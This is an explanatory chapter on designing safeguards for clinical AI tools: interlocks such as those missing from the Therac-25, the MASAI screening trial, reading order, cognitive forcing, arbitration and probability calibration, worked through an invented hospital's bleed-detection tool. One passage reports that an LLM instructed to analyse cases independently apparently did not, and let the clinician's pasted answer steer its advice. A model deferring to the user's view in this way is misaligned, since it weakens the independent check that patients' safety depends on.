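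The 84% is optimistic too. At the current threshold, 8 of the 50 unflagged bleeds are ones that radiologists miss even when they read carefully. If those 8 are also the ones the model scores lowest, all 25 newly flagged bleeds will come from the other 42. The total would then be 12.75, no better than before. Whether a threshold change helps therefore depends on which additional bleeds it flags, and overall sensitivity does not show that. A hospital can check by rerunning the model on its own past scans at the new threshold and examining the newly flagged bleeds.

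### The safeguard missing from the Therac-25

The measures described so far address foreseen errors. An interlock can also limit the harm from an undiscovered fault, as long as it works independently of the faulty part.

The classic case of a missing interlock is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor its electron beam and mechanical interlocks to block unsafe settings. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. Eleven machines went into use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that there were six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that some of the patients died.

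Two of the overdoses happened in 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In the first, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that she needed "e" for electrons, and corrected the entry within seconds. The machine was already setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software did not register the correction. One part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons while other settings remained those for X-rays, and the software did not check that they matched. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's documentation did not explain, and displayed a dose that was far too low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later.

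The Therac-20 had the same programming error, and nobody had noticed. At the University of Chicago, new classes of students training on one made so many odd corrections at the console that fuses blew and the machine shut down, sometimes three times in a week. The shutdowns were a nuisance, but the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

AECL's first remedies for the Therac-25 addressed individual causes. After an early overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, changed it and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. An independent consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one then. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, hospital staff discounted a machine fault partly because of AECL's claim. After the Tyler accidents, AECL told users to pull the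 cap off the cursor key and tape the contacts open. A second overdose at Yakima then exposed a different software error.

The final plan of 1987 corrected the Therac-25's known errors and added safety features it had lacked: a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, and interlocks on the turntable's position. An FDA official later wrote that nobody could be certain they had found every software problem, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. He didn't need a complete list of the faults because the circuit responds to the radiation itself, whatever fault caused it.

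Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe. A manufacturer that retrains its model after every missed bleed risks repeating AECL's mistake. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) adds that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, so software that was safe in one setting may not be safe in another. If the haemorrhage tool has a good record at a hospital where two radiologists read every scan, that may be largely because the second radiologist catches errors, and a hospital with only one would be buying the software without that safeguard.

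### Independent checks on a diagnosis

A radiotherapy interlock can rely on a circuit that measures radiation, but no sensor can establish whether a scan shows a bleed. Interlocks around a diagnostic tool therefore mostly prevent procedural errors rather than wrong diagnoses. For example, the software can block a flag if the patient's number does not match the scan, which keeps the flag off the wrong patient's record and costs almost nothing.

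It could also hold any report that contradicts a flag until a second radiologist has looked at the scan. In the invented hospital, this would require about 955 second readings a year, nearly all for false flags, and would catch at most 4.5 missed bleeds. The interlock would not affect the 50 bleeds without a flag.

A second algorithm could look for the bleeds that the first one misses. If each tool misses 10% of bleeds and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same bleed only 1% of the time, so 5 bleeds a year would go unflagged instead of 50. If each also wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans, the two together would produce about 1,800 false flags instead of 950. But the errors are probably related if both models learned from similar scans and both struggle with faint bleeds. In the worst case, the second tool adds false flags and finds no new bleeds. The same reasoning applies to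 LLM systems, for which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) suggests layers of heterogeneous filters.

An AI tool can also check clinicians' work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. In such a design, the AI cannot make a radiologist less careful with a particular scan or overrule a radiologist's suspicion. The drawbacks are that it adds meetings and saves no reading time.

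### How the MASAI trial divided the work

System design includes choosing how much of the reading to give to the tool, and the best evidence on this choice comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

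1. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.
4. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

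The design combines several of the measures above. The score determines which examinations get an independent check, and the tool cannot dismiss an examination because at least one radiologist reads every one.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
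| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm, so the benefit of finding more depends on their type. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more cancers in situ (68 versus 45), which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to stay harmless.

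The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that margin. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

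The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so roughly two thirds of the gain comes from additional detection alone. Some of those 76 women will have had a dangerous cancer found years earlier than otherwise, but others may have had one that would never have troubled them, which raises sensitivity just as much. Longer follow-up could distinguish between these cases.

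In the trial, removing the second reader from about nine in ten examinations did not reduce cancer detection. This supports the change for experienced screeners (14 of the 16 had more than five years' practice) using one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The trial does not support removing the last reader, because every group had at least one reader. According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), the trial's lead author said the results do not justify replacing staff.

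### When the tool stops working

A breakdown matters more when the tool has taken over more of the work. In MASAI, software failures left 342 examinations in the AI group (about 0.6%) without an AI analysis, and these went to standard reading. This fallback is easy to provide for a few hundred examinations over 20 months. But in a long outage, readings per woman would rise by 80%, from about 1.15 to 2.07, and a clinic that had let half its radiologists go would have no one to do the extra readings.

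A scan has no flag if the tool found nothing or if it never ran. If the screen looks the same in both cases, a crashed server can make 10,000 scans a year look as if the tool found nothing. The software can prevent this with a fail-safe default, marking every scan "not analysed" until a result arrives. Gutfraind and Bier also recommend fail-safe design for LLM systems, so that an anomaly puts the system into a safe state, such as human intervention.

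Human intervention is a safe state only if staff are available and can still do the work unaided, and long reliance on the tool may erode that ability. To maintain this fallback, the hospital has to keep spare reading capacity that it rarely uses, and the longer the tool works, the more tempting it becomes to cut that capacity to save money.

### Whether a human check adds safety

Most of the designs above leave the final decision with a clinician. Critics of this arrangement argue that the clinician may add nothing or even worsen the result, and they often cite a 2024 trial.

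Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, alongside their usual resources. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians gained little from the model because they lacked practice in writing prompts, but the trial did not test that explanation.

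Later trials have had more mixed results. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tested a version of GPT-4 built with instructions to collaborate on the diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% and 82% in two AI workflows and 75% with conventional resources only. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The better design thus let clinicians benefit from the model, but there was still no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

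In the 2026 trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the LLM alone, a result the researchers call rarely demonstrated. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found a weaker result in radiology cases. Standard LLM advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), though the format of the advice made a large difference.

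So clinicians do not reliably improve on the model, and the reason is partly arithmetical. A check corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let *a* be the share of the tool's answers that are correct, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of correct answers that the clinician wrongly overrides. The check reduces the number of errors only if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

Suppose clinicians wrongly override 1% of a tool's correct answers. If the tool is right 90% of the time, they need to catch more than 9% of its errors for their review to prevent more errors than it causes. If the tool is right 99% of the time, they need to catch more than 99%, which no one does. This is the best argument for letting a tool act alone. As tools improve, a check of constant quality eventually does more harm than good, and it also takes staff time. Leveson makes a related engineering argument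 that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to detect errors, particularly if the design gives them no way to do so. A largely nominal check may also discourage the hospital from adding an effective one.

But the inequality, like a test score, weights all errors equally, and clinical errors rarely do equal harm. A radiologist who wrongly doubts a clear scan prompts a colleague to take another look, while one who wrongly accepts a scan as clear may let a patient die. If the hospital counts a missed bleed as 100 times worse than a needless second look, the required catch rate for the 99% tool drops from 99% to about 1%. The human check is therefore most useful where one kind of error is far worse than the other and the safer response has little downside, and least useful where overriding the tool is as dangerous as following it, such as in a choice between two risky treatments.

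The test scores may also overstate the model's ability. In a prepared case, someone has already examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones, which suggests that the published cases may have been in its training data. The same article cites a pooled accuracy of 52.1% for generative models across 83 studies, and expert physicians' accuracy was 15.8% higher. That average is a poor guide to current models because several of the models included are now years old, but the problem with published cases affects any model trained on public text.

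Toma and Yusupov object to automation on different grounds, arguing that leaving clinicians with only the hardest cases breeds complacency and erodes expertise. Tools work best on common presentations, so the easy cases are the ones a hospital would automate. The article is a perspective and does not measure either effect. MASAI is a partial counterexample because its radiologists still read every examination, though they read most of them once instead of twice.

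A hospital can let an AI tool act alone in some cases and require human review in others. The haemorrhage tool already acts alone when it orders the queue, where a mistake delays the reading but the radiologist can still find the bleed. It could not safely clear every unflagged scan, because 50 bleeds a year would go unread, compared with the 20 that radiologists miss on their own. The hospital might let it clear only the 5,000 scans with the lowest scores. Suppose these contain 5 bleeds, and a radiologist reading all 5,000 would find 3 of them. That is about 1,700 readings for each bleed found, and the hospital could reasonably ask whether the same hours would find more bleeds among the other 5,000 scans.

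The hospital would find it hard to tell whether the tool misses 5 bleeds a year or 15. While radiologists read every scan, they discover at least some of the tool's misses. Once they stop, the hospital learns of a missed bleed only if the patient returns. Radiologists could read a random tenth of the cleared scans, but at 5 misses a year that sample would contain, on average, one bleed every two years, far too few to reveal that the tool's misses had tripled. Before it stops having radiologists read the cleared scans, the hospital would need pooled evidence from many hospitals, or a trial like MASAI in which no radiologist reads the lowest-scoring scans in one group.

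## Setting rules for when and how the tool is used

After the redesign, the invented hospital's tool sorts the reading queue, and radiologists still read every scan. The hospital now needs a *use protocol*, a written set of rules for how the radiologists work with the tool. The protocol states who may use the tool and for which patients, what they check first, whether they judge a case before or after seeing the output, and what happens when their judgment differs from it. It also covers escalation, records and breakdowns. The healthcare workers interviewed for Health Education England's *Systems impact* wanted protocols for breakdowns in particular, with routes for reporting errors and a fallback workflow for system failures and for patients the tool isn't suitable for.

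### A protocol for the haemorrhage tool

For the CT example, the rules fit on one page. The time limits are invented.

1. *Patients and users.* The tool runs only on adult head CTs. Radiologists may read with it once they have passed the hospital's user test. Trainees also need a consultant on call.
2. *Checks before use.* The radiologist confirms that the tool is running and that the name and date of birth on each scan match the request.
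3. *First reading.* The radiologist searches the whole scan and records "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". Only then does the software show whether the tool flagged it.
4. *No flag.* The absence of a flag is not a finding. Nobody cites it in a report, shortens a search because of it or sends a patient home on the strength of it.
5. *Disagreement.* If the tool flagged a scan that the radiologist read as clear, the radiologist looks again at the marked area and records what explains the flag, such as a calcification. If nothing explains it, a second radiologist reads the scan without seeing either opinion. If the radiologist sees a bleed that the tool did not flag, the finding stands unless a second radiologist rejects it.
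6. *Escalation.* The radiologist phones the treating doctor about any bleed at once. A scan marked "unsure" goes to a second radiologist within 30 minutes.
7. *Records.* The software stores the first reading, the tool's result, the final reading, the time of each and the reason for any change.
8. *Failure.* Scans marked "not analysed" join the queue by clinical urgency. If the tool returns nothing for 15 minutes, the radiologist reports the fault and the whole queue reverts to that order.
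9. *Missed bleeds.* Anyone who discovers one tells the head of radiology, who reviews the stored record.

A busy department is most likely to resist rules 3 to 5, because they take time on every scan and most of that time is spent on scans without a bleed.

### Who reads first

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes three reading orders. A tool is a *second reader* if the radiologist opens its results only after reading the scan, and a *concurrent reader* if the radiologist sees the images and the results together. If the tool is the *first reader*, the radiologist only checks its results.

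*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, seeing the AI's results first raised accuracy slightly when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and lowered it when the AI was wrong (62% versus 66%). Overall, the first group missed 16% of the findings that were present and the second group 17%, and both spent about 190 seconds on each image.

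The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so many of the answers they kept were worse than the advice they rejected. Answering first protected them from bad advice largely because they ignored most advice.

The invented hospital can put numbers on this trade-off. Radiologists who read carefully and without help miss 20 bleeds a year, of which the tool flags 12. If *r* is the share of those 12 that they correct once they see the flag, then:

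missed bleeds = 12 × (1 − *r*) + 8

With *r* at 5%, the total is 19.4, so the tool prevents almost no misses. With *r* at 62.5%, it is 12.5, the same as in the earlier calculation with radiologists who saw the flags and stayed fully alert. The total cannot rise above 20 as long as the first reading stays careful and nobody withdraws a correct finding, whereas in the earlier calculation it reached 29.5 when the catch rate fell to 50%. Reading first therefore limits how much harm the tool can do, and rule 5 is meant to raise *r*. The 5% is probably too low for bleeds, because Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which experts disagreed, and many of the findings were not dangerous.

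The order in which readers see the scan and the AI's results matters most when the readers are inexperienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of them unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that residents gave higher likelihood scores when they saw the AI's results while reading, although this did not significantly change the overall risk categories. A hospital that tests a reading order only on its consultants could easily miss this effect.

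On sensitivity and time, the evidence does not separate the second reader from the concurrent reader. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled seven studies of lung nodules on CT. Sensitivity rose under both orders:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change in reading time per scan (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
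| Tool as second reader (5 studies) | 21–73% | 38–86% | 78 seconds longer (58 shorter to 213 longer) |
| Tool as concurrent reader (3 studies) | 64–72% | 80–84% | 11 seconds shorter (499 shorter to 476 longer) |

The rows come from different scans and readers, so the gains are not comparable, and neither change in time is statistically significant. Singh and colleagues say their intervals are probably too narrow. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more of them with AI. The European guide cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster and performance was only very slightly worse. A second reader probably adds some time, but nobody yet knows how much.

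*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. A person read every mammogram in that study. Radiologists cannot safely check only the scans that the haemorrhage tool flags, because it leaves 50 bleeds unflagged.

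### Making the user commit to an answer

Rule 3 is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a deliberate interruption that makes people think a case through before they accept an easy answer. The idea is older than clinical AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

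The experiment that made cognitive forcing popular in AI research tested decisions about food, not diagnosis (Buçinca et al., 2021, *To Trust or to Think*). The 199 participants, recruited online, saw photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise.

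| Share of participants who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It made no difference to overall accuracy. These averages imply that participants under forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. They also rated the system as more complex. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a simple delay. The participants were laypeople, though later articles sometimes describe them as clinicians.

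Clinical tests since then have given mixed results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Those who used the AI as a final check undercounted awakenings by about 24 percentage points less than those who had it from the start. Many still preferred to have it from the start because they found the work faster and felt more confident. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosing rare diseases became substantially more accurate whether the AI joined during their reasoning or after it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does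 What?*, a study of the roles people give to LLMs, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

With LLM advice, answering first may even be a disadvantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, although their overall scores did not differ significantly. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 723 for clinicians who answered first and followed every instruction. The model on its own scored at least as well as the clinicians did with its help, so being slow to adopt its answers was more likely to lower a clinician's score. Reviewing the AI's opinion still helped those who had answered first. Their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were much more willing to revise their answers than the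 veterinary radiologists, possibly because the model listed each point of disagreement and commented on it.

Unlike a flagging tool, an LLM can be influenced by the clinician's own answer. Clinicians in the trial pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that the clinician's answer can make the model's advice better or worse. Advice influenced in this way is a weak check on the clinician's judgement, so a protocol for LLM advice should have clinicians write down their answer but withhold it until the model has given its own.

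Forcing is thus easiest to justify where accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, or where the user often has information that the tool lacks. For the haemorrhage tool, rule 3 also produces a record of how well radiologists read scans without help. Patients may also prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, an experiment with written scenarios, their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor had judged the case first.

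### When the radiologist and the tool disagree

Most double-reading programmes settle disagreements by *arbitration*, in which another person or a meeting decides. The simplest rule would be to always follow either the tool or the radiologist. But always following the tool would lead the hospital to report 950 bleeds a year that do not exist, while always following the radiologist would mean the flag only affected the order in which scans are read.

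Using an AI reader tends to increase arbitration, which takes staff time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites two examples from mammography. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing the second radiologist with AI kept cancer detection about the same but increased arbitration by 38%. In an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, the AI cut human readings by 41% but increased arbitration by 11%. In the haemorrhage example, radiologists who read first would face about 960 flags a year, or fewer than three a day, on scans they had read as clear. Rule 5 sends most of these back to the same radiologist for a brief second look, so a colleague is needed only for the unexplained flags.

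The colleague reads without seeing either opinion because arbitration needs an independent judgement. As *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out, arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. If a bleed is so faint that the tool and the first radiologist both miss it, they agree and nobody arbitrates, so no disagreement rule can catch those 8 bleeds a year.

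Rule 5 also calls for an explanation of the flag, and rule 7 for the reason behind any change. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* shows why the reasons are worth recording. Residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their rating and their confidence in it. When they changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A radiologist who writes "small bleed in the marked area, missed at first" has looked at the scan again, while one who writes "agree with AI" may not have.

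### When the tool flags nothing

Of the hospital's 10,000 scans, 8,600 carry no flag. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They expect it to grow as users come to trust a tool, and to be worst under time pressure, when a tired reader can take a missing flag as a reason to stop searching. They also expect it to go unnoticed in incident reports, because the record shows only that a radiologist missed a bleed, with no wrong advice from the tool. They did not test this hypothesis.

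Karraz and Shahin argue that cognitive forcing cannot help when the AI makes no recommendation, because there is then no moment at which to interrupt the user. In their example, a radiologist must record an independent assessment only if the AI has flagged something, so the flaw is in that protocol rather than in cognitive forcing itself. The protocol also reveals the flag, because the request for an assessment appears only on flagged scans. Rule 3 avoids both problems because it applies to every scan, and the radiologist learns whether there is a flag only after recording a reading.

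The worklist can still show radiologists the AI's result before they open a scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this in Germany's screening programme. Radiologists could choose between software with AI support and software without it, but the worklist already showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software and then switched to the other program for the rest, partly because this made consensus meetings easier. The hazard log lists the same weakness for the haemorrhage tool. Its software could hide the list, serve one scan at a time and mix flagged scans with those that are urgent for other reasons. Radiologists would then find it harder to guess whether a scan was flagged, but some will still search less carefully when they suspect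 it wasn't.

A missing flag can also lead a radiologist to withdraw a correct finding. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 18 of the 70 revisions withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. Careful radiologists find 42 of the 50 unflagged bleeds, and if they withdrew 5% of those 42, the hospital would miss two more bleeds a year. Rule 5 therefore does not let a radiologist withdraw a bleed just because the tool did not flag it. Rule 4 applies the same caution in the emergency department, where a doctor waiting for the report might take "no flag" as permission to discharge the patient.

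### Signing off notes drafted by a language model

Many clinicians now start their notes from a draft that an LLM has written from a recording of the consultation. In its 2025 guidance on products that do this, which it calls ambient scribing, NHS England expects clinicians to review and correct the draft before using it. A clinician's signature on the note shows that they accepted it, but not that they compared it with what the patient said.

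Careful review is hard because nearly everything in the draft is right. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, by Asgari and colleagues, reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, based on clinicians' checks of almost 13,000 sentences. At that hallucination rate, a reviewer reads nearly 70 sentences for each invented one. Newer models may do better, which would make the remaining errors even harder to find. Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations because nothing on the page shows that, for example, an allergy is missing.

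In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without edits. The messages were shorter than a clinical note and were simulated, so the figures may not apply to notes. The study does show that requiring physicians to review AI drafts does not guarantee that they will review them thoroughly.

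A stricter sign-off rule would adapt the reading order by having the clinician write one line with the diagnosis, any change of medication and the follow-up plan before opening the draft. The clinician would then compare that line with the draft, check doses, allergies, the side of the body and every "no" or "denies" against the record or the recording, and sign before seeing the next patient, while the conversation is still fresh. Nobody would act on an unsigned note. The rule would use some of the time that the draft saved, and its benefit is inferred from the studies of images and diagnosis.

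### Whether people will follow the rules

The main objection to protocols is that people skip steps under pressure. The best-known test of this is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items that the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

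The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

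One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Another is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. The first study also had no control group, so it may have overstated the gain. Ontario's result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a slight rise. The two studies are not enough to choose between these explanations, but they show that a hospital should not take a completed form as proof of a safer process.

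There are signs of the same problem with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 6 of the 70 clinicians did not always follow the procedure, and all six were in the group that had to answer first. This was during a supervised one-hour session with a facilitator present, so compliance is likely to be worse on an unsupervised night shift.

Software can enforce part of the protocol by withholding the flag until the radiologist records a reading. At ten seconds a scan, this adds only about 28 hours a year. For a patient who is deteriorating, the radiologist needs an override that shows the flag at once and prompts for a reason afterwards. But software cannot make the radiologist search the scan before recording a reading. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "no bleed" after two seconds, look at the flag and only then read the scan, which turns the tool into a concurrent reader.

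An audit can detect when first readings have become a formality, because rule 7 requires every first reading and its time to be stored. The head of radiology can look for readings too quick to include a full search and for heavy use of the override. The record also shows bleeds that a radiologist first read as clear and then confirmed after seeing the flag. Careful radiologists overlook 12 flagged bleeds a year, so there should be at most about one such case a month. Nine in three months would suggest that radiologists are no longer doing the first reading properly. An audit that counted only completed readings would miss this, because the readings would be completed either way.

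## Making the tool's output clear

The protocol for the haemorrhage tool hides the result until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. The result's effect then depends on how the radiologist interprets it. A red mark next to a scan could mean "this patient has a bleed", "this patient may have a bleed" or "read this scan early", and only the last matches the tool's intended use.

### What the screen has to convey

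With each result, the radiologist needs to know what the result means, how certain it is, whether the patient falls within the tool's intended use, what the tool did not examine, and whether the tool is working. The messages below are invented examples.

| What the radiologist needs to know | Bare display | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|
| What the output means | "Positive" | "Possible bleeding in the outlined area" |
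| How certain it is | "0.91" | "Of 100 scans flagged at this hospital, 32 showed a bleed" |
| Whether the patient lies within the intended use | Nothing | "Not analysed: patient under 18" |
| What the tool did not examine | Nothing | "Bleeding check only; top four slices unreadable" |
| Whether the tool is working | Nothing | "Analysed at 03:12" or "Not analysed: server fault" |

Some of this information is the same for every scan, and radiologists will soon stop reading a sentence that is always there. The designer can build it into the layout instead. A column headed "Bleeding check" makes the tool's scope clear, while one headed "AI result" suggests that the tool looked for everything. This matters because a patient with a head injury may also have a fracture. Radiologists tend to search less thoroughly after finding one abnormality (*satisfaction of search*), and an outline around a bleed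 could make this worse.

Messages that vary between scans should be easy to tell apart at a glance. For example, "not analysed" should differ from "no flag" in shape as well as colour, so that a tired or colour-blind radiologist can still distinguish them.

### From a score to a probability

Many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A radiologist who sees 0.91 may conclude that the patient has a 91% chance of a bleed, especially if the brochure advertises 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But in the invented hospital, only 32% of flags are correct, because healthy scans outnumber scans with a bleed by 19 to 1. The tool wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy scans, which produces more false flags than there are bleeds.

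The share of flags that are correct is the *positive predictive value*:

share correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the proportion of all scans that show a bleed. The same tool therefore gives flags of very different value in different places:

| Setting, with 10,000 scans | Scans with a bleed | Flags | Share of flags that are correct | Unflagged scans with a bleed |
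|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 1% | 1,080 | 8% | 1 in 892 |
| The invented hospital | 5% | 1,400 | 32% | 1 in 172 |
| Trauma centre | 20% | 2,600 | 69% | 1 in 37 |

A manufacturer that displays "32% of flags are correct" on every screen would mislead both the clinic and the trauma centre. Each hospital has to calculate the figure from its own scans and check it again when its mix of patients changes.

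The hospital can go further and replace the score with a *calibrated* probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 30% of the scans given a value of 30% show a bleed. To calibrate the tool, the hospital runs it on past scans, groups them by score and counts the bleeds in each group. Suppose the 500 flagged scans with the highest scores contain 400 bleeds, and the other 900 flagged scans contain 50. A flag in the upper group then means an 80% chance of a bleed, and one in the lower group less than 6%, but a single red mark would look the same for both. Since 5% of all scans show a bleed, a flag in the lower group adds almost nothing to what the radiologist could assume before the tool ran.

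Calibration has limits. If 5% of scans contain bleeds, a tool that gave every scan a 5% probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not separate scans with bleeds from those without. A tool can also be calibrated on average while overstating the risk for one group of patients and understating it for another. Even when the figure is accurate, a radiologist who sees that only 1 in 172 unflagged scans contains a bleed may reasonably search less hard, which is another reason to show the figure only after the first reading.

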